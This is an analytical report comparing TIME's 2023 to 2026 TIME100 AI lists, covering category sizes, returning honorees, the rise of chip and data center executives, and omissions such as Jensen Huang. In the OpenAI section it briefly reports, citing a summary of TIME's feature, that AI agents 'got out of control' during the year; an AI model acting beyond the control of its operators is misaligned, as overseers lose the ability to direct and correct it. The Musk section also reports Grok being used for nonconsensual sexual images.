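# Who made the 2026 TIME100 AI list, compared with the 2023, 2024 and 2025 lists

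## How TIME chooses the list and how its four editions can be compared

The TIME100 AI is an unranked yearly list of the 100 people whom the American news magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence (AI). TIME created it in the spirit of the TIME100, its list of influential people in all fields. It published the first edition on 7 September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the next three on 5 September 2024, 28 August 2025 and 27 August 2026.

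TIME sorts the people it names, the honorees, into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers, but does not define these categories. Judging by who is in them, Leaders mostly run large companies, and Innovators mostly build products or make art with AI. Shapers are a mixture of officials, campaigners, investors and corporate policy staff, and Thinkers are mainly researchers. The executive editor, Naina Bajekal, came closest to an official explanation in the first edition, when she described wanting only three kinds of people: industry leaders, outsiders grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators using AI on social problems.

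### Category sizes

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) has 95 entries for 100 people, because four entries are joint. OpenAI executives Mark Chen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman share one, and Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei share another. The other two pairs are Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie of the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, and Pat Grady and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Counted by person, there are 26 Leaders and 25 Innovators. The other 49 people are Shapers and Thinkers, probably 25 and 24 respectively.

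The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, printed the 2023 names by category, leaving out only Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, whom TIME lists among that year's Leaders. Wu (2024), writing for the news site BTW Media, gave the category sizes for 2024. For 2025, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2026) lists 23 Leaders and 24 Innovators. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV listed in Time magazine’s ‘Most Influential People’* (2025) puts the number of Thinkers at 25, which leaves about 28 Shapers.

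| Edition | Leaders | Innovators | Shapers | Thinkers | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| 2024 | 15 | 25 | 36 | 24 | not known |
| 2025 | 24 | 24 | about 28 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 26 | 25 | probably 25 | probably 24 | 95 |

(The 2025 row adds up to 101. TIME ran 100 entries that year, and one of them covers two people, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta.)

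TIME still chose many executives in 2024, although the 2024 row shows only 15 Leaders. In its press release for that edition, TIME (2024) counted 40 chief executives, founders and co-founders, so at least 25 of them were outside the Leaders category. Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language news site, listed several of them among the Innovators, including Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, and Andrew Feldman of the chip maker Cerebras.

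TIME has also put the same people, or people in similar jobs, in different categories from year to year. Three investors were Leaders in 2023 (Reid Hoffman, Marc Andreessen and Daniel Gross), but the investor Peter Thiel was a Shaper in 2025, and so are Sequoia's Grady and Lin in 2026. An associate director of NIST, the US standards agency, was a Shaper in 2023, but its director, Arvind Raman, is a Leader in 2026. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell were Thinkers in 2023 and Shapers in 2025. A change in the size of a category is therefore poor evidence of a change in who gets on the list, and any comparison of occupations has to start from the individual names.

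### From nominations to a list

*How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) is the oldest and fullest account of the method. It describes how editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut the hundreds of resulting nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone on the list. Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief, writes the letter that introduces each edition; Bajekal led the selection in 2023.

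Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed led the selection in 2024 and began consulting members of the previous year's list, as TIME (2024) explained in the editor's letter. Javed oversaw the 2025 edition, for which TIME (2025) again described months of research and recommendations from industry leaders and dozens of experts. Climate Change AI (2025), a nonprofit with an honoree on that year's list, said in its announcement that TIME's staff examined the past year's key stories in AI as well as asking for names. This presumably favors nominees who represent one of those stories over people who have simply remained important.

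Javed was lead editor again in 2026. According to The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, she ran the selection over several months and worked partly from recommendations by industry figures and experts, so the procedure seems to have changed little. TIME credits 17 reporters on the 2026 list, up from 11 in 2025.

TIME has not said how it judges influence. In the letters for the first three editions, Jacobs gives no criteria and does not explain how the editors weigh nominees against each other. The State of AI objects that the word "influential" covers very different things. Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of the Chinese chip maker SMIC, is on the 2026 list because his decisions limit what China can manufacture, and Paris Hilton is on it because a great many people hear what she says about AI.

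The same commentary also criticises how TIME gathers nominations. If TIME asks established people for names, the list partly measures whom the field would like to see recognised rather than who is changing things. This seems right as far as it goes, especially for 2024, when TIME consulted earlier honorees among others. But the editors make the final selection, and some of their choices are hard to explain as the industry's favourites. The 2026 list includes A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, as a Leader while his company is suing OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME that the development of superintelligence has to stop. The commentary's point about delay is harder to answer. People become visible well after they do the work, so a process that begins by asking prominent people for names will tend to miss those who are about to matter.

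### Four letters, and a phrase that appears twice

Jacobs's letters are a guide to what TIME was looking for each year, and the emphasis shifts a good deal.

In his 2023 letter, he explained why a list about AI should be a list of people, calling the group "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology. Much of the letter covered that year's alarm about human extinction, including the joint statement that hundreds of scientists and company heads had signed in May. In 2024 he focused on concentration in the industry, writing that a few technology giants had replaced start-up laboratories as the dominant force because the start-ups depended on them for money and computing power. He paired Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, with Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the messaging service Signal and criticises that dependence. He also noted that many of the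 people in the issue were motivated by safety concerns.

The 2025 letter is mostly about money and hiring. TIME (2025) compared the contest for AI researchers, with reported nine-figure offers, to free agency in professional sport. It also said investment in computing equipment was growing nearly four times as fast as the economy. Later in the letter, TIME gave examples of warnings, including those from Pope Leo XIV and the researcher Yoshua Bengio.

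By 2026 the emphasis was on conflict. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026) quoted Jacobs calling the AI landscape "explosive and divisive". His examples are Elon Musk taking a leading AI company public, Dario Amodei clashing with the Pentagon, Larry Ellison of Oracle racing to build data centers, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI developing Chinese models that sometimes beat American ones.

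TIME introduced the 2024 letter by promising "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) appears under the same sentence, with "second" changed to "fourth". Someone may just have copied the line from an old page, but the numbers better support a literal reading, in which the list is meant to bring in new people. That is not quite the same as judging afresh each year who the 100 most influential people are.

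### How many people come back

Nine of the 100 people on the 2024 list had also been on the 2023 list. TIME named six of them in its press release: Altman, Dario Amodei, Huang, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. A seventh was Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a new company (University of Toronto, 2024).

For 2025, Jacobs wrote that only 16 honorees had appeared before, and Catholic Online's *Pope Leo XIV Named Among TIME100 AI Leaders of 2025* (2025) repeated the figure. Comparing the editions identifies at least 11 of them, most of whom run companies. Altman, Amodei, Huang and Bengio returned again. Musk, Wang, Li and Russell came back from the 2023 list, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Steve Huffman of Reddit and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank came back from the 2024 list.

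Nine of the 100 earlier honorees returned in 2024, and 16 of 191 returned in 2025. These rates are nearly the same, so the increase from nine to 16 is not a sign that turnover was slowing.

At least nine people returned in 2026. Eight of them turn up in a count that covers 55 names (all the Leaders, all the Innovators and four Shapers):

- Altman and Dario Amodei
- Musk, last on the list in 2025
- Brockman, Daniela Amodei and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, all from the 2023 edition
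- Liang Rubo, head of the Chinese company ByteDance, and Feldman of Cerebras, both from 2024

The ninth is Yann LeCun, a 2023 honoree who has since left Meta to start his own company. The total for all 100 names may well be higher.

A stricter comparison uses complete categories. Of the 48 Leaders and Innovators in the 2025 edition, only three (Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk) are among the 51 in 2026. Six people appear in those two categories in both 2023 and 2026, so TIME seems more willing to bring someone back after a gap than to keep them on from one year to the next.

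Companies stay on the list longer than individual people do. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had its chief executive on the list in 2023 and has its chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, in 2026. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was a Leader in 2025, and He Tingbo, one of its directors, is a Leader in 2026. Andy Jassy represented Amazon in 2025, and Matt Garman, who runs the company's cloud business, represents it in 2026. In cases like these, a new honoree is weak evidence that TIME thinks power in the industry has moved.

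At least two people, Altman and Dario Amodei, have been in all four editions. Bengio was in the first three. Musk has been in every edition except 2024, when social media users accused TIME of bias for leaving him out, the New York Post (2024) reported. Huang was in the first three editions but not the 2026 one, an omission that Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) called inexplicable.

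An absence is therefore difficult to interpret. Most honorees drop off the list after a year, so a missing name need not mean that the editors think the person has lost influence. But TIME does make exceptions, and has made them for Altman and Amodei every time. Although a preference for new names can explain why a given person is missing, it can't explain why TIME made exceptions for some familiar people and not others.

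### Counting by occupation

TIME's own tallies are of limited help for comparing occupations. The Daily Tribune reported 43 "corporate leaders and founders" for 2023, and TIME's press release for 2024 had 40 "CEOs, founders and co-founders". These may or may not be the same group, since a founder can lead a charity and a senior manager need not be a chief executive. A comparison across four years needs one set of definitions, applied to each person's title as TIME prints it:

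- A company executive is a founder, senior manager or investor in a company. Anyone who fits this group and another one goes here.
- A researcher has a university, institute or non-managing scientific post.
- A safety and evaluation figure works chiefly on the risks of AI or on testing models, and is not a company executive. Heads of government testing bodies belong here.
- A policymaker is a legislator, minister, regulator or official of an international body, other than the head of a testing body.
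- A labor and civil society figure speaks for a union, campaign, nonprofit or organised group of workers or artists.
- An artist or celebrity is known mainly for creative work or fame and does not represent an organisation.

This report counts people rather than entries. The Leaders category grew from 24 people in 2025 to 26 in 2026 but had 23 entries in both years, so the entire increase comes from joint profiles. OpenAI's single entry adds three executives to the count.

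Putting company executives first also distorts the count, mostly for researchers. Li was "Professor, Stanford University" in 2023, so she counted as a researcher. In 2025 TIME also printed her post as chief executive of the start-up World Labs, so she counted as a company executive, although she still helped to run a Stanford institute. Enough scientists on the list now run companies that they need to be discussed alongside the researchers, even though they are counted under business.

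Printed titles can put actors in different categories. Natasha Lyonne was on the 2025 list as co-founder of a film company, so she counts as an executive. Ben Affleck is listed in 2026 as "Actor and filmmaker" and counts as an artist. Joseph Gordon-Levitt co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI, so he counts under civil society. A few people don't fit any category well, such as Peter Steinberger, whose 2026 title is "Creator, OpenClaw". Because the groups are so small, a difference of one or two people between editions may be due only to the wording of a title. A count that covers fewer than 100 names can support a minimum but not a percentage.

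## Company executives: from AI laboratories to chips and data centers

By these definitions, 44 of the 100 people on the 2023 list were company executives, close to the Daily Tribune's figure of 43. The 2024 list had 43 executives, and the 2026 list has at least 51.

These figures count chief scientists and vice presidents as senior managers, but not people who lead a single team or department. They also leave out heads of nonprofits, which excludes Meredith Whittaker of Signal in 2023 and Utkarsh Saxena of Adalat AI in 2026. Looser rules would bring the 2023 figure to about 50, so the totals are only useful for comparing editions under the same rules. TIME's own tally of 40 for 2024 is a little lower, partly because it leaves out senior managers like Mira Murati, who was then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

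The 2026 figure is a minimum because the count covers only 65 names. TIME's list page supplies 46 of the 51 executives: 25 Leaders, 19 Innovators and the two Sequoia investors. TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026) adds another co-founder of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), a summary of the list on the Chinese news site Phoenix, adds the last four, who are scientists now running start-ups (Murati, Fei-Fei Li, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun). Clark, Li, Murati and Sutskever had been on the list before, so the number of returning honorees in 2026 is at least 13, not nine.

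The number of executives rose from 44 in 2023 to 51 in 2026, partly because more of them shared entries. All four joint entries in 2026 are for executives, and together they add five people. The only joint entry for executives in 2023 was for Dario and Daniela Amodei. The number of entries for executives rose from 43 to at least 46.

Most of the change since 2023 is among the Innovators. Only 11 of the 23 Innovators in 2023 were executives, because TIME gave nine places to writers, musicians and other artists. In both 2024 and 2026, 19 of the 25 Innovators were executives.

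### What kinds of company they run

The table groups the executives by type of company. AI laboratories are companies whose main business is developing their own AI models, including Google DeepMind (which Google owns) and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's laboratory, xAI). Large platforms are companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba. The last group contains all other companies, including application start-ups, robot makers and consultancies, and its boundaries are approximate.

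| Kind of company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (51 names) | 2026 (65 names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | 14 | 9 | at least 8 | at least 17 |
| Large platforms | 6 | 9 | at least 6 | at least 5 |
| Chips and computing capacity | 2 | 6 | at least 5 | at least 9 |
| Investment | 4 | 3 | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| Applications and other | 18 | 16 | at least 20 | at least 18 |
| All executives | 44 | 43 | at least 41 | at least 51 |

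The 2024 column fits what Sam Jacobs wrote that year about technology giants displacing the start-up laboratories. Executives of laboratories fell from 14 to nine, and executives of large platforms rose from six to nine. But TIME also chose mostly new people that year, which could explain at least part of the change. It had already named most of the obvious laboratory executives in 2023, but not Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

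The 2026 list has many more executives from chip and data center companies than the 2023 list, but no fewer from AI laboratories. It includes at least 17 laboratory executives, more than any earlier edition with a full count.

The laboratory executives on the 2026 list come from more companies than those on the 2023 list. The 14 in 2023 came from six companies, and 11 of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The 17 in 2026 come from 13 companies. The additional companies include national or regional developers, such as Sarvam AI in India and Domyn in Italy, and the four scientists' start-ups mentioned above. Two of those start-ups, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, have founders who left OpenAI.

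### The Leaders category, year by year

The Leaders category is the best place to check whether the list shifted toward hardware, because the full category is available for all four editions. In the next table, "chips" covers companies that design or make chips, and "computing capacity" covers companies that build data centers and rent out access to them.

| Leaders | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
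| AI laboratories | 9 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Large platforms | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Chips | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Computing capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other companies | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Not company executives | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All Leaders | 25 | 15 | 24 | 26 |

Seven of the 26 Leaders in 2026 are executives at companies that supply chips or computing capacity. Hock Tan of Broadcom, He Tingbo of Huawei and Liang Mong Song of SMIC are the chip executives. Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, Josh Payne of Nscale and Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services sell computing capacity.

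TIME named two such Leaders in 2023, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sandra Rivera, who ran Intel's data center and AI group. It again named two in 2024, Huang and C.C. Wei of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. In 2025 it named five: Huang, Wei, Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm, Rene Haas of the chip designer Arm, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei.

Counting only this category makes the turn to hardware seem to start in 2025. The category's low figure for 2024 omits four more heads of chip companies, whom TIME listed among that year's Innovators: Lisa Su of AMD, Jonathan Ross of Groq, Andrew Feldman of Cerebras, and Christophe Fouquet of ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. TIME also put Su on the cover and published a long interview with her.

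Counting the Innovators together with the Leaders gives a fairer comparison across years. Suppliers of hardware and computing capacity made up 2 of the 48 people in these two categories in 2023, 6 of 40 in 2024, 5 of 48 in 2025 and 9 of 51 in 2026. The nine include Feldman, who returned to the list, and Sanjay Mehrotra of the memory-chip maker Micron. Their share rose most in 2024, two years before commentators noticed a turn to hardware.

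The data center business is new to the 2026 list. The number of chip executives among Leaders and Innovators has hardly changed since 2024 (six in 2024, then five in both 2025 and 2026), and nearly all the growth in 2026 comes from the four people who sell computing capacity.

The 2025 count of five leaves out two Leaders who could be included. Andy Jassy runs all of Amazon, including the cloud business that Garman represents in 2026, and Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies operates data centers in Africa. Counting both would raise the 2025 figure to seven, the same as in 2026. Even so, no Leader on an earlier list ran a company like Intrator's or Payne's, which do little except supply computing power for AI.

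As hardware gained places among the Leaders, investors lost the most, going from four in 2023 to none in 2026. Part of this is only a change of category, since Sequoia's two investors are Shapers in 2026. The laboratories had nine Leaders in 2023 and eight in 2026, so hardware's gains did not come from them.

### Were the 2023 Leaders mostly laboratory founders and academics?

The State of AI describes the 2026 Leaders as "stacked with people who own physical objects" and says the category was mostly laboratory founders and academics in 2023. It lists nine hardware owners, but two of them, Mehrotra and Feldman, are Innovators. The other seven are the same Leaders as in the table.

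The description of 2023 is wrong, because TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* gives none of the 25 Leaders a university title. Eight of them founded AI laboratories: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI. The closest to an academic post is Marc Raibert's job as executive director of the Boston Dynamics AI Institute.

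The other 16 were four investors and 12 company executives, including Alex Karp of the defense software company Palantir and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Most of the professors that year were Thinkers, so the commentary may have been describing the whole 2023 list. Most of the Leaders had founded a company of some kind. The category did change in the direction the commentary describes, but by less than it claims, because almost everyone in the category ran a business in both years.

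### Oracle, Broadcom and the companies that supply computing power

The 2026 profiles explain why TIME considers suppliers influential, and in both Ellison's case and Tan's the answer involves their customers.

*Larry Ellison* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Oracle as a smaller cloud provider than Amazon, Microsoft or Google that set itself apart by borrowing. Ellison was willing to take on about $130 billion of debt to build data centers. In January 2025 he joined President Trump and Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a joint venture worth up to $500 billion, in which Oracle would help build data centers for OpenAI. Perrigo concludes that Oracle's fortunes are now closely tied to OpenAI's.

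Broadcom designs chips for particular customers, which they use instead of or alongside Nvidia's general-purpose chips. Booth (2026), another TIME reporter, traces this business to Google's tensor processing unit, a chip for AI calculations that Google first deployed in 2015. Google now trains its main Gemini models only on these chips, which are in their eighth generation. In April 2026, Google extended its partnership with Broadcom to 2031.

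Other Broadcom deals soon followed. In April, Anthropic agreed to use several gigawatts' worth of Google's chips, and Meta extended its agreement with Broadcom the same month. In June, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a processor it developed with Broadcom. Tan led the purchase of Broadcom for $37 billion in 2016, and Booth puts the company's value today at roughly $1.8 trillion.

Tan is also moving Broadcom into finance. The company is launching a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone that is meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, starting with $35 billion to support Anthropic's expansion. Because Broadcom is helping to finance its own customer, it depends heavily on Anthropic's success, much as Oracle depends on OpenAI's.

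Ellison and Tan are on the list largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need so much computing power, so it is hard to treat the hardware executives as rivals who have taken influence from the laboratories. If the laboratories' demand fell, the case for including their suppliers would presumably weaken.

The other sellers of computing capacity broadly fit the same pattern. The American company CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips to AI developers, and the British company Nscale builds data centers for the same market. TIME probably chose so many people in this business partly because its editors had spent a year covering it. According to The State of AI, Jacobs's 2026 letter refers readers to the magazine's articles on data centers in places from a valley in Arctic Norway to communities in Tennessee and Texas.

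### OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk

OpenAI's joint entry comes with a long feature based on dozens of interviews. 凤凰网 says it describes a difficult year in which senior staff left, AI agents got out of control, and the company faced a public backlash and fierce competition from Anthropic. The company's leaders are still optimistic. They think they have corrected their mistakes in products and operations, and they plan to build a personal assistant, their own chips, data centers and consumer devices, while giving safety renewed attention.

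The feature also helps explain why TIME named three people. Altman is still chief executive and the public face of the company, but Brockman now runs much of the business, including revenue and product marketing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, coordinates the research teams. He estimates that OpenAI is 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), though he is guessing about his own company's progress on a scale that nobody has defined.

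凤凰网, citing the Amodeis' profile, reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in both valuation and revenue, helped by Claude Code, a tool that writes and debugs programs from written instructions. The State of AI also attributes Anthropic's success to its strength in coding and in sales to businesses, and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public.

The number of executives a laboratory has on the list is a poor measure of whether it is ahead. Anthropic's position has changed, but its three known executives on the 2026 list, the Amodeis and Clark, are the same three as in 2023. OpenAI had four in 2023, including Sutskever, who is now listed for his own company.

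TIME listed Musk as founder of xAI in 2023 and 2025, and as chief executive of SpaceX in 2026. According to TIME's *Elon Musk* (2026), he merged the two companies and took the combined company public in June at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, in what TIME calls the largest public offering in history. SpaceX then announced plans to buy the coding start-up Cursor for $60 billion.

The profile is also fairly critical. It says people used Musk's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without their consent, and that xAI did not strengthen its safeguards until two weeks after this became known. In the latest safety rankings by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, xAI dropped to seventh of nine developers. None of the nine scored above C+, according to TIME. 凤凰网 misreported this as a C+ for xAI itself, which is a reason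 for some caution about its paraphrases of the other profiles.

Musk's entry shows that TIME can list someone for the scale of what they did in a year without suggesting that its editors approve of it. The profile quotes him saying that AI will "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would like to be alive to see it happen even if it weren't.

### Cursor, Harvey and other application companies

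Application companies mostly build products on other companies' models. Their number on the list has stayed roughly level since 2023, but the kinds of work they cover have changed. In 2026, the Leaders and Innovators include for the first time the head of a company that makes coding tools (Michael Truell of Cursor) and the head of one that makes software for lawyers (Winston Weinberg of Harvey).

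The State of AI, citing TIME's profile, reports that Harvey was worth more than $11 billion in March, over twice its value the previous June. More than 75 of the 100 American law firms with the highest revenue are its clients. The client list is better evidence of influence than the valuation, since it means that most of the top law firms have at least signed up for the same product.

Cursor is larger, but its position is weaker than its size suggests. More than half of the Fortune 500 were using it by the middle of 2025, and 凤凰网 reports that it earns more than most AI laboratories. But it depended on models rented from other companies. Its main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, then brought out competing products, Claude Code and Codex, and could undercut Cursor by offering their own models through them at steep discounts. Joining SpaceX would give Cursor access to a laboratory's own models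 and give SpaceX a successful coding product.

If other application companies are also bought, some of them may soon count as parts of a laboratory or a platform. In any count by type of company, a purchase can move an executive from one row to another without changing what the person does.

Medicine is the only 2026 application that isn't new to the list. Daniel Nadler's OpenEvidence, which doctors use to search medical research, and Suchi Saria's Bayesian Health follow many medical companies from earlier years. The 2023 Innovators included Neal Khosla of Curai, an online medical service, and Alison Darcy of Woebot Health, which made a mental health chatbot. The 2024 list included Shiv Rao of Abridge, whose software writes up doctors' notes, and Chris Mansi of Viz.ai, whose software looks for signs of disease in medical scans.

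One of the most widely used products on the 2026 list, the AI agent OpenClaw, did not come from a conventional company. Peter Steinberger released it as free software in November 2025. Nine months later, the project had ten people and more than 387,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, 凤凰网 reports. TIME gives Steinberger's title as "Creator", so he is not counted among the 51 executives.

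## The missing chip and laboratory chiefs, and the celebrities who were included

TIME's 2026 list includes at least nine people who supply chips or computing capacity, but not Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, is the most valuable such supplier. Within days, his absence was the main complaint about the list in the press. Critics also objected that TIME left out Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind but included the actor Ben Affleck and the socialite and television personality Paris Hilton.

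News outlets criticized different omissions. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?* named Huang, Zuckerberg and Hassabis, while Tom's Hardware concentrated on Huang and Su. Benzinga's *Godfather Snubbed* (2026) dealt only with Huang, and doubted that many people could think of 100 names more important than his. In Taiwan, 沈's *AI教父們集體消失！時代雜誌百大榜單沒有黃仁勳 驚見名媛、男星* (2026) said that the "godfathers" of AI had all disappeared. That is an exaggeration, since Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei are all among the Leaders.

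### The case for Huang

Gizmodo based its argument on Nvidia's history and revenue. Nvidia first built its graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games in the 1990s. Two decades later, researchers realized the chips were well suited to the enormous calculations behind neural networks, the systems that ChatGPT and other chatbots run on. In its latest quarter, Nvidia took in $96.2 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

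Gizmodo also pointed to two kinds of power that Nvidia's revenue doesn't measure. The US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, has restricted exports of Nvidia's chips to China, which makes the chips a source of leverage between the two countries. Nvidia also takes part in so many of the circular deals behind the data center boom, in which companies finance their own customers, that some people call it the "central bank of AI".

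Tom's Hardware made a better argument by looking at the hardware executives TIME did choose. Micron supplies Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that its AI chips need. CoreWeave and Nscale are two of the biggest cloud companies that buy Nvidia's GPUs. Broadcom and Cerebras offer alternatives to those GPUs, and Huawei and SMIC are part of China's effort to do without Nvidia. TIME named executives from Nvidia's suppliers, customers and competitors, but not Nvidia's own chief executive. If Michael Intrator of CoreWeave is influential because he rents out Nvidia's chips, it is hard to see why the man who sells him those chips wouldn't be influential too.

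Both articles make a claim that is too broad. Tom's Hardware claims that Huang's GPUs power the training of all frontier models, but Google trains its main Gemini models on its own chips, as TIME's profile of Hock Tan explains. Gizmodo suggests that TIME favored pop culture icons over the heads of "picks and shovels" companies, giving Nvidia, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC as examples. This is true of those three companies, but hardware companies in general were better represented in 2026 than in any earlier edition.

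The critics could also have named C.C. Wei of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. He was a Leader in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the Leaders or Innovators in 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, both Leaders in 2024, are also absent from those two categories. Nobody from Microsoft or Meta is in either category this year.

### Nvidia's only honoree

The only person from Nvidia on the list is Josh Parker, its head of sustainability, who is among the Thinkers. According to Tom's Hardware, his profile is mainly about the energy and water that data centers consume. It covers the tripling of Nvidia's Scope 3 emissions (those of its suppliers and customers) in two years, and the company's move to full liquid cooling in its new Rubin systems. Parker told TIME that Nvidia is "at the center of the AI revolution", and critics give much the same reason for including Huang.

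Parker's selection is reasonable on its own. TIME reported on data centers for much of the year, and the resources they use are an important part of that story. Parker presumably has some say in how much power and water Nvidia's products need. But Huang is his boss, and it would be strange to think Parker has more influence over the company's effect on AI, or even on the environment.

Parker is not one of the 51 company executives counted earlier, because he runs a single department. Nvidia had an executive on each of the first three lists but has none on the 2026 list.

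### Four of the eight Architects of AI

TIME named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year in December 2025, an honor separate from the TIME100 AI, although a Tom's Hardware headline uses that name for the list. Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) explains that the magazine deliberately chose the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI" instead of the technology, although it had chosen the personal computer in 1982.

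South Asian Daily describes one of the covers, which imitates a famous 1930s photograph of workers having lunch on a steel beam. TIME replaced the workers with eight technology leaders: Huang, Su, Zuckerberg, Hassabis, Musk, Altman, Dario Amodei and Fei-Fei Li. Of these, only Musk, Altman, Amodei and Li are on the 2026 TIME100 AI list.

| Architect of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
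| Sam Altman | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dario Amodei | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Elon Musk | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fei-Fei Li | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Jensen Huang | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Demis Hassabis | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mark Zuckerberg | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lisa Su | no | yes | no | no |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

(For Hassabis and Su, the 2025 column covers only the Leaders and Innovators, the two categories in which TIME had listed them before.)

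TIME included six of the eight on each list from 2023 to 2025, leaving out a different pair each time. The 2026 list leaves out four, so the critics are right that it stands out, but the difference is only two people.

The table also suggests that some of the four omissions deserve more attention than others. Su has been on only one of the four lists, so her return would have been more surprising than her omission. Hassabis had probably already dropped off in 2025, four months before TIME put him on the cover as an Architect. Zuckerberg had been on two lists in a row. Huang's omission is the hardest to explain, because he is the only one of the four who had been on every earlier list, and Deseret News (2025) reported that TIME's December cover story, eight months before the 2026 list, put him at the center of its account of the AI boom.

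TIME named Altman, Amodei, Musk and Li again, though it had just as much reason to feel that it had honored them enough for one year. That reason doesn't explain on its own why it left the others out.

Hassabis may be missing for a simpler reason. Gizmodo calls him the "recently departed" chief executive of DeepMind, and if he had left or was about to leave when TIME was choosing, the editors may have found him difficult to place. TIME did name Ilya Sutskever in 2024 after he left OpenAI, and Yann LeCun in 2026 after he left Meta, but both had started new companies by then. The 2026 Leaders still include someone from DeepMind, Lila Ibrahim.

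### The same complaint in 2024

The 2024 list left out Elon Musk but included the actress Scarlett Johansson. TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* argued that Musk should have come first. It cited his cluster of AI chips, which it called the largest in the world, and the video that millions of Tesla cars collect for training AI. The writer also thought that Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, did not belong in the top 100.

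TweakTown was right that Musk was missing from the 2024 list, but wrong that Altman and Zuckerberg were too. TIME listed both as Leaders. The writer may have mistaken the people on the magazine's cover for the main names on the list. The article mentions Huang, Su and Brownlee as people on the cover, and TIME's picture credits for the cover include those three and Johansson but not Altman or Zuckerberg.

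The article blamed politics for Musk's omission, because he was supporting Trump's campaign for president. That looks less plausible now, since TIME put Musk back on the list in 2025, after he had worked in Trump's government, and named him again in 2026. Turnover is probably a better explanation, as only nine people from the 2023 list returned in 2024.

Benzinga's headline compared Huang's omission with Musk's. Musk's absence lasted only a year, and Huang's may too. But Musk was one of 91 people from the first list who were left off the second. Huang had already kept his place twice when most others lost theirs, so ordinary turnover explains his absence less well.

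### Are the celebrities new?

TIME has included artists and entertainers since the first edition, when it described the honorees as "leaders, policymakers, artists, and entrepreneurs". The next table shows how many artists and celebrities were in each edition. Its last column covers only the Innovators category, which allows a fairer comparison than totals for incomplete lists.

| Edition | Artists and celebrities | Among the Innovators |
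|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at least 9 | 9 of 23 |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 of 25 |
| 2025 | at least 2 | at least 2 of 24 |
| 2026 | at least 3 | 2 of 25 |

The nine in TIME's first edition included three artists, Stephanie Dinkins, Sougwen Chung and Linda Dounia Rebeiz, and two musicians, Grimes and Holly Herndon. The others were the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, the manga writer Rootport, Charlie Brooker, who created the television series *Black Mirror*, and Lilly Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*.

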